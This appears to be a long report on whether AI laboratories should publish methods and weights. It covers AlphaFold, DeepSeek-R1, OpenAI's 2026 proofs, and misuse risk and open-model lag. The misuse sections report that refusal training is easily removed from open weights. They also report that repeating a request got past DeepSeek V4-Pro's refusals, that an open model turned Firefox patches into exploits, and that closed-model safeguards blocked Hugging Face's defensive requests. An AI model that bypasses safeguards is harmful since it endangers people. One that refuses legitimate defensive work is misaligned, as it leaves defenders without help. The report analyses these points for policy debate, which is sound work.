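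The rebuilt models eventually did things that AlphaFold 3 could not. AlphaFold 3 predicts where a molecule binds, while *Boltz-2* introduced a model that also predicts how tightly it binds, which helps show whether a drug will be strong enough to work. Elton and Estep, who work for a non-profit that develops open-source vaccines, tested how well 15 open tools predicted binding strength for 853 antiviral compounds. Boltz-2 was one of the two best machine-learning tools overall, though results varied a lot between viral proteins.

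Keeping AlphaFold 3 from companies therefore gave Isomorphic about six months before a free, fairly similar model was available for commercial use. Its lead on antibodies lasted longer, but that was because others found the performance hard to match.

### What journals require now

The dispute does not seem to have led to stricter rules. *Nature*'s policy still favours sharing code, and its editors can still make exceptions, as they insisted in the May 2024 editorial. *Science* also accepted a partial release when it published the AlphaMissense paper. Wankowicz and colleagues had mainly asked *Nature* to enforce its existing rules, including the one that lets reviewers see the code.

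Pressure from scientists, rather than from the journal, seems to have led DeepMind to release the code. DeepMind promised to do so after more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, and *Nature* then said it would update the paper once the code was available. *Nature* had given up its leverage by accepting the paper without the code.

A stricter journal might not have got DeepMind to disclose more, since the company could have published a report on its own website instead. The editors based their argument for flexibility on this possibility, and Isomorphic has since published a report on its next system that way.

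### AlphaGenome and Isomorphic's drug design engine

DeepMind has been more open with AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA sequences control gene activity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) put the code under Apache 2.0 and make the weights free for non-commercial organisations. Researchers may modify the weights and share them with other non-commercial users, which the AlphaFold 3 terms do not allow. As with AlphaFold 3, companies may not use the weights, even for non-commercial research. Nobody may use them in treating patients.

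Isomorphic, by contrast, released no code, weights or pseudocode for its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, which it announced on 10 February 2026. It published a 27-page technical report but did not offer a public server. The company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a public test, which uses proteins and ligands unlike those in the training data. It also claimed that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a drug binds better than the slow physics simulations that chemists usually rely on. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and that the company had no plans to reveal how they work.

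Outsiders can check AlphaFold 3's results on the same public test, but for IsoDDE they have only Isomorphic's figures. AlQuraishi nevertheless considered IsoDDE a major advance. He was most impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules, which suggested to him that the company had done "something pretty novel". But he said scientists knew nothing about the details.

Outside researchers don't know whether the improvement in Isomorphic's engine comes from a better method or better data. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to get access to other companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data made much difference, because his own team is still getting large improvements from public data. If he is right, others may be able to catch up, though they will have to find the method themselves. Isomorphic's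 investors do not seem to mind the secrecy. In May 2026 the company raised $2.1 billion to expand the engine, according to AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*.

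## What do other researchers gain from publication?

Google published the Transformer, and much of today's AI industry grew out of that paper. Isomorphic, by contrast, has kept its best method secret.

### The Transformer

Eight Google researchers described the design in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. The best translation programs of the time mostly read a sentence one word after another, so each step of the calculation had to wait for the one before. The Transformer compares all the words at once, which suits GPUs because they do many calculations in parallel. Its central operation, *attention*, fits on one line:

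Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V hold these lists for the whole sentence, and d is the length of a key. To update one word, the network multiplies its query by every word's key, which gives each word a score. It then divides the scores by √d to keep them from growing so large that one word gets almost all the weight. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 (scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%). The word's new representation is the sum of all the values, weighted by those shares.

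A university group could check the English-to-German translation result in "Attention Is All You Need". The larger of the paper's two main models, which beat the previous best system, trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. That is 672 GPU-hours, far less than 1% of what Facebook used for its main run when it rebuilt AlphaZero.

Google also released the training code, so the Transformer does not quite prove that an idea is enough by itself. But three later systems used its ideas without needing the weights of the 2017 translation models. OpenAI used the half of the design that generates text for its first GPT model in June 2018, which it trained on about 7,000 unpublished books for a month on eight GPUs. Four months later Google built its language model BERT from the other half, and it was using BERT in its search engine by the end of 2019. DeepMind adapted attention to proteins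 for AlphaFold 2.

Publication also let rivals correct each other. In 2020 OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's error falls as it grows, which implied that developers should spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to test this and concluded in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed its Gopher model, with 280 billion, for about the same computing power. Later developers, including OpenAI, saved money as a result. A year later, the GPT-4 report omitted the figures that rivals would have needed to make another such correction.

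The spread of one design may also have a drawback. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 before leaving OpenAI, complains that all the major laboratories now optimise the same Transformer technology and that researchers outside the mainstream struggle to find a place. He blames competition, rigid organisation and high pay more than the paper.

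### AlphaFold 2 and the work of experimenters

The Transformer mattered most to people who build AI systems, whereas most of those who gained from AlphaFold 2 have never trained a neural network. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in July 2021, with the weights and the code for running the model. A week later it opened a database of about 350,000 predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Within a year the database had grown to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every catalogued protein. Biologists can look up a protein there without owning a GPU. By DeepMind's count in late 2025, more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold, over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries.

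Predictions help experimenters determine protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, a detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but not the phases of the waves, which researchers need to calculate the structure. A good enough guess at the structure supplies approximate phases to start from. The crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested how often AlphaFold's guess is good enough, using 215 structures that other scientists had recently added to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. They gave an automatic procedure only the protein sequences and the X-ray data. In 87% of cases, the procedure placed at least half of the protein's backbone within 2 ångströms of the published model.

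Researchers had already crystallised and solved all of those proteins, so the 87% is weak evidence of how many additional structures AlphaFold makes possible. Terwilliger's group also found that predictions do not replace experiments. The typical distance between a prediction and the experimental structure was 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals.

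A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than other structural biologists. Their structures were also more likely to differ from known ones. This is evidence against the worry that predictions would make experimenters idle. The analysis also found that papers connected to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as typical structural biology papers to be cited by clinical articles, and more likely to be cited by patents.

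The 40% figure probably overestimates AlphaFold's effect. Researchers chose whether to use it, and busy, well-equipped groups may have been quicker to try a new tool and would have submitted more structures anyway. The comparison with typical papers has a similar problem, because a paper that uses the most talked-about method in biology is not typical. A citation in a clinical article also doesn't show that the research has led to a treatment.

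The database, the weights and the training code also helped different people. The database was enough for someone who wanted to know the shape of one protein. BindCraft, an open program for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, needs the weights because it runs AlphaFold 2 in reverse, repeatedly adjusting a sequence until the network predicts that it will bind. A website that returns finished predictions doesn't allow this. Between 10% and 100% of BindCraft's designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target.

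DeepMind did not publish the training code, however, so outsiders could use AlphaFold 2 but could not study how it learned. To do that, AlQuraishi's OpenFold group first had to write a version that others could train. The group trained it on deliberately restricted sets of proteins and found that it generalised surprisingly well, even when they had removed almost every example of some common structural shapes.

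Companies benefited from AlphaFold 2 later than academics did, because its weights were for non-commercial use only until DeepMind lifted the restriction in January 2022. DeepMind excluded companies again with AlphaFold 3.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that a model could solve much harder problems if it reasoned at length before answering, but OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published a training method that worked, along with the weights of its model R1, under a licence that lets anyone sell products built on R1 or train other models on its answers.

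The most instructive version is R1-Zero, an intermediate model. DeepSeek started from its V3 base model, which had only learned to predict text, and set it problems whose answers a program could check. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did following the required format. The model saw no human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and compared the answers with each other:

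Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for the i-th answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose one answer in four is right, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, while limiting how much the model can change at each step. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every answer has the same reward. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek also used some worked examples to train R1.

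Outsiders reproduced the basic effect within days. Students at Berkeley trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle and said it learned to check and revise its own attempts for less than $30 of computing. This showed that the mechanism was real, though only on a toy problem.

Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published procedure to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. The researchers suspected that the paper had left out important details, and worked out their own. Their revised method, DAPO, reached 50% in half as many training steps, and they published its code and data. The gap between 30% and 47% is a fair measure of how much a skilled team was missing with only DeepSeek's paper, and the three points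 above 47% are progress on the method.

Some caution is warranted about all such scores because Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data private and the AIME 2024 questions were public before these models came out. The contamination that the Olmo 3 team described could explain part of the gains.

The full training data and the training code stayed private. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, started a project called Open R1 within a week to rebuild them, and published a large set of worked solutions for others to train on. No outside group seems to have repeated the full training of the 671-billion-parameter model.

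DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 during peer review. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025 after eight experts had reviewed it, making R1 the first major language model to be peer reviewed. The published version gave the cost of the reasoning training, about $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. In response to the suspicion that it had copied o1, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's reasoning, but that web pages in the base model's training data may have contained text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data.

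Small research groups mostly used the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers, because the smallest runs on a laptop. Large companies benefited at least as much. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers by the end of January, and the search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship.

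### Results that OpenAI announced before releasing them

OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 also rest on published work. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, relied heavily on a strategy from mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The company's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, thinks mathematicians would have finished by the 1990s if ten people like Balaban had worked on the problem (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

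OpenAI first described its Navier–Stokes proof on a call with reporters. The Next Web pointed out that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already posted proofs of closely related results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI then released a paper and its own Lean version.

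Within a month, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, which outsiders could not have learned from a press call. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who studies the paper is not studying the proof that the computer checked. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

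By 21 September the same model had solved more than 100 other open problems, and OpenAI was debating how to tell mathematicians, according to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members, who include Witten and Timothy Gowers, are unpaid and publish their advice.

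On 6 October OpenAI released nearly everything at once, 722 papers on 372 problems. Some soon needed retraction or correction, and one mathematician said a journal editor would have thrown a paper on a favourite problem in the bin, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" in its *Statements* (2026). Its members object to laboratories testing their models on advanced problems at all, so a better release would not have satisfied them. But the complaint about readability is serious for anyone who wants to build on the work, because mathematicians could not use many of the files even though they had them all.

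On 26 October, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to study its results and turn "raw research data into scientific understanding" (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*). SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* describes how OpenAI shared the three results. It posted a geometry proof, which settles the Kakeya conjecture, straight online. It also published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems, while a group including two of the people who proposed the conjecture began to check and explain it. It gave the Yang–Mills material only to a committee of five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross.

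OpenAI had produced that proof on 9 September. According to its announcement, quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), it postponed release because of the work's length and complexity until it had finished the Lean version on 16 October. The committee then decided to wait longer. The committee released the Lean code, about a million lines, on 10 November, once it was satisfied that the code proved what it should. It withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which its members did not claim to fully understand, until 25 November.

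*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee's defence. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to judge whether it proves the announced theorem. An earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues shows that the committee spent much of its time on this, comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. The five physicists therefore favour holding such material for a short, fixed time and releasing it with an assessment. But they accept that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and say they will not delay releases before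 physicists have discussed the matter.

Critics objected to the delay and the choice of readers. The day before the announcement, AGMAI had advised companies not to choose who sees results first, because doing so gives unequal access, lets the company benefit from those people's reputations and introduces selection bias. It recommended sharing results through scientific repositories outside the company's control instead.

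Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a longstanding critic of hype in his field, made the most specific complaint. OpenAI's announcement had promised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. When the documents came out, Woit pointed out in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory they describe has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks the necessary Higgs field. He argued that for a month nobody outside OpenAI could challenge the claim. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he also disputes that OpenAI has solved half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, because the official statement excludes existence proofs that establish too little about the resulting theory. The committee judged otherwise, and specialists can now argue the point from the published text.

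The committee's experience is good evidence that somebody should check a result before people rely on it, but weaker evidence for secrecy. The group studying the Exponential Time Hypothesis checked the proof while everyone else could read it, and Hansen's team found the Navier–Stokes mismatch because the files were public. The delay would have made more sense if OpenAI had also kept quiet, but readers had its description of the physics from the first day and lacked only the means to test it.

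The committee's head start was also short. Woit writes that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive their own explanations from it and publishing them. If agents can do this routinely, releasing the formal proof while withholding the written one achieves little.

Secrecy can also spread from companies to academics. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI drew on his unpublished work, which the company denies. In *Getting Access*, Woit relays a second-hand report that some sessions of a physics workshop in October were for academics only, because participants feared that people connected to the laboratories would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. The fear is understandable, since OpenAI says it reached a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after starting its effort.

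Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has refused to slow the flow of results (TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz*).

### Publication is one difference among many

Whether a system was published or kept secret only partly explains what followed its release. Researchers publish thousands of network designs, and hardly anyone uses most of them. Publication made it possible for the Transformer to spread, but it spread because it worked very well and suited the hardware. AlphaFold 2 had decades of free experimental data to learn from, and it solved a problem that many laboratories shared. R1 came from a company that was trying to catch up and had less to lose by publishing.

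Some of the gains would also have come anyway, a little later. The same week DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot published a paper on a similar way of training a model to reason. David Baker's group at the University of Washington built a protein model, RoseTTAFold, after hearing DeepMind outline AlphaFold 2 at a conference in late 2020. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but came out in the same week as DeepMind's paper.

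A fairer test would compare similar results from the same field and time, some published and some not. The economist Heidi Williams found such a case in the human genome. The company Celera sequenced many genes before the public project did, and sold access to its data until the public project sequenced the same genes, at most two years later. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's genes attracted roughly 20–30% less later research and product development, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

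Nobody seems to have done this for AI models, and it would be difficult because there are few leading systems, each company decides for its own reasons which ones to publish, and a rival often releases something similar within months.

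## Does withholding an algorithm or model prevent misuse?

Criminals and hostile governments can use what a laboratory publishes. Laboratories often cite this danger alongside their commercial reasons for secrecy, and *Nature*'s editor mentioned biosecurity when she defended publishing AlphaFold 3 without its code. How much withholding helps depends on which parts of a system the laboratory keeps back and how soon someone else releases something similar.

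### The case for withholding

Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the best-known version of the safety argument in March 2023. According to Fox Business, he saw no sense in open-sourcing AI for anyone who expects it to become "extremely, unbelievably potent". He was talking about future models. According to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said in April that current models were not yet very capable. He granted that open models keep power from concentrating among the people who build AI, but still thought opening very powerful models would be irresponsible.

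The argument for withholding is strongest for weights, because a developer can't take them back or monitor their use once people have them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the developer can no longer improve the safeguards as new weaknesses appear. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

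A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. If a model might help someone cause a disaster, it can therefore make sense to wait even when the disaster is unlikely. But waiting only works while attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere, and several strong developers still publish their weights.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

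The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the question more broadly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He argued that, in the short run, this spreads existing techniques to more people at little cost. He thought the effect was good but small, since companies already published so much.

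The medium-term effects are harder to predict. If a law or norm made every company publish, companies might spend less on research because they would earn less from their ideas. A single company that publishes more probably speeds up progress, especially if it publishes theory rather than a product that competes with commercial ones. Bostrom expected faster progress to do more good than harm over this period because the economic benefits would be so widespread.

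He did see a case for exceptions, such as code for autonomous weapons. But most basic AI research has many applications. Google could not have withheld the Transformer from propagandists without also withholding it from translators and biologists.

Bostrom's main worry was about the long run, when several projects might be racing to build AI more capable than people. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead and a safety method would delay it by four. It can use the method and still finish first. But if publishing its algorithms and code has cut its lead to two months, it can win only by skipping the method. Bostrom concluded that openness about code and science could make it more likely that no project can be careful and still win.

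In the long run, openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains from AI for itself. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to want the benefits of AI soon, while someone who counts all future generations equally has more reason to wait for a safer version. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a project's goals was probably good on either view.

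The heads of AI companies now make a similar argument about nations. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because slowing down more would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument too. Secrecy protects a lead, but the lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety, and a company can just as easily use it to get further ahead.

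### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Bostrom was mostly concerned with competitors. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, look at people who want to do harm, and ask whether a publication helps them more than it helps those trying to stop them. They leave out the other benefits of science, so their answer is only one part of a decision about publishing. The main factors are these:

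| Factor | Publishing is safer when |
|---|---|
| What attackers know already | they could discover the idea themselves, or would hear it from each other |
| Attackers' ability to use it | they would not read or understand it, or would still need a lot of money and skill |
| Transferability | they cannot turn a defence into an attack, for example by using a detector to learn how to avoid detection |
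| What defenders know already | defenders had not yet noticed the danger, or lacked the idea for a remedy |
| People available | many more people will work on a defence once they know |
| Existence of a defence | a good one is possible |
| Cost of spreading the defence | one organisation can fix the problem for everybody |

The case for publishing is strong for flaws in ordinary software. An attacker could probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Computer security experts therefore usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker some time. The case is much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to get rid of the master-key system. The case is weaker still for research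 on how to make a virus if nobody can make a vaccine.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had borrowed the habits of computer security without checking whether those habits suited AI. They think openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security. This seems right for AI-written disinformation, since nobody can send out an update that makes people harder to fool.

They also find that publication helps moderately skilled attackers most. The best-equipped attackers may not need a paper, and the least skilled can't use one, although they may be able to use a finished tool.

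AI has also made the software case less reassuring than it was in 2020. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A short delay between publishing a fix and delivering it did not matter much when writing an attack took an expert's time, but it matters more now.

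### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first prominent test of withholding a language model for safety. In February, OpenAI published a paper on the model and released the weights of its smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It held back three larger versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, fake product reviews and fake comments. It released these versions in order of size in May, August and November.

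OpenAI used the pauses between GPT-2 releases to study the model with outside partners, and reported the results with the final release. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest version, which was already public, scored 6.72. Another group found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

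In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, using a collection of web pages similar to OpenAI's unpublished training data. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that releasing only part of a system was therefore futile. Gokaslan also compared OpenAI's pause of several months with the delay of about a month that is common before disclosing software flaws.

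A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. They published the code immediately but at first gave the larger model weights only to researchers who asked by email. Several months later, they released those weights to everyone.

OpenAI's caution kept a model like the full GPT-2 off the internet for about six months, but the last eleven weeks of withholding achieved little. The students' model does not seem to have caused a wave of fake news. This suggests that OpenAI overestimated GPT-2's danger, though people who publish machine-written text rarely admit it, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Shevlane and Dafoe would also object to the students' reasoning. They think researchers should ignore the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

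Developers still delay publishing weights, but usually for reasons other than safety. The research firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that the delays were getting longer overall and that the reasons were shifting from safety reviews to commerce, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an exception. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed that Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring. The weights were public by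 October, when Epoch AI ran the Firefox experiment.

### Marginal risk

Releasing a dangerous model may add little harm if people can already do the same things with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, therefore proposes judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what those tools allow. For fake emails that steal passwords, for instance, this means asking how many criminals already send, how well spam filters and other defences stop them, how much the new model would improve them, and whether the defences could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk. A study may show that a model gives out dangerous information about biology, for example, without checking whether people can find the same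 information on the web.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of the open-weight models that others had already published.

If developers use this approach one after another, each may correctly find that its model is only a little more dangerous than the last one, while the total danger grows a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe's question helps here. A company can reasonably ignore harm that people can already do with weights they have downloaded, because no company can prevent that any more. Ignoring harm because a rival might release a model next month that allows it is less reasonable, since the rival may be making the same calculation.

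It is also hard to decide which existing models to compare a new one with. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good at specific hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 still added to the risk of misuse, because Anthropic can monitor and ban users of Opus, whereas AISI's tests of the open models met almost no resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got round this.

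The open models were also cheaper. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got just as far. Both stopped well before the end, and the network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that either could break into a well-protected company.

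Defenders gain from open weights too. @IT reports that when Hugging Face came under attack, closed models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

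Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that safeguards can hinder honest users. Publishing the weights is one solution, but a company can also give vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Defenders must then apply before an attack, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

### How many months does withholding buy?

If other developers will release the weights of an equally capable model in six months, a company that withholds its own weights delays unrestricted access by six months. Several groups have estimated this delay.

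Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights on its first day, people would have had a downloadable model of that quality 64 days sooner. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The gap at release shows no clear trend, as it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

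The gap in hacking ability is longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

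Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of about four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on those whose questions are secret. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because open models may have scored higher on public questions that appeared in their training data.

Most of these figures probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The figures also apply only to attackers who can run the best open model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised processors for running Kimi K3. The best open model that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used,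 far more than the difference between the best open and closed models. This gap protects people from lone attackers for a while, although an attacker can rent the hardware to run a larger model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer's GPU catch up with the leaders within a year (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this and later estimates).

Withholding a model gains less time when one company does it alone than when others do the same. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the Chinese laboratories had also kept their weights private, withholding would have gained about six months instead of three, assuming that Amazon did not learn much from the Chinese releases.

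Measures other than withholding papers also affect how fast others catch up. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories had made distillation harder.

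AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A software company could do a great deal in six months, but a hospital with old equipment might do very little and be no safer when the delay ended. AISI also warned that earlier gaps don't show whether open models will soon match the sudden improvement in hacking seen in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

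### Why algorithms and weights pose different risks

People need skill, data and computing power to use a published algorithm. Facebook needed 2,000 GPUs to rebuild AlphaZero. Large companies and governments have that many, but ordinary criminals do not. Anyone using published weights needs only the hardware to run the model, and perhaps a little further training to remove its refusals.

Publishing an algorithm therefore adds more to the race that worried Bostrom, while publishing weights adds more to the misuse that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss. A company worried about criminals should mainly protect its weights, and can publish a good deal about its methods. A company worried about a careless rival has more reason to keep its methods secret. Publishing the weights gives that rival a strong model, but not the methods for building a better one.

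The two risks are partly linked, though. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper published without practical tools often leads other people to make them. OpenAI published GPT-2's method and withheld its weights, and the Brown students used the method to train a model whose weights anyone could download. Training a leading model now costs far more than $50,000, so fewer groups can do this, but a single group that publishes its weights would make the model available to everyone.

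### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company can also keep a model to itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Their most common explanation, in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to help its competitors. Ten mentioned limited computing power, which a company might rather use for its own research than for customers. Only six mentioned security or the danger of others copying the model's abilities.

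The sample is small and not representative. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the team had approached some of them because they had written about AI improving itself. But later events partly support their views. Seven months later, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, although it cited safety as its reason and did not keep the model wholly internal.

Others in the study, in ten interviews, thought that companies could not hold back their best models because they need revenue and investment. A start-up founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key is to show investors growing revenue. Several people in the study suggested that a company could still earn revenue by selling a weaker version and withholding the full one.

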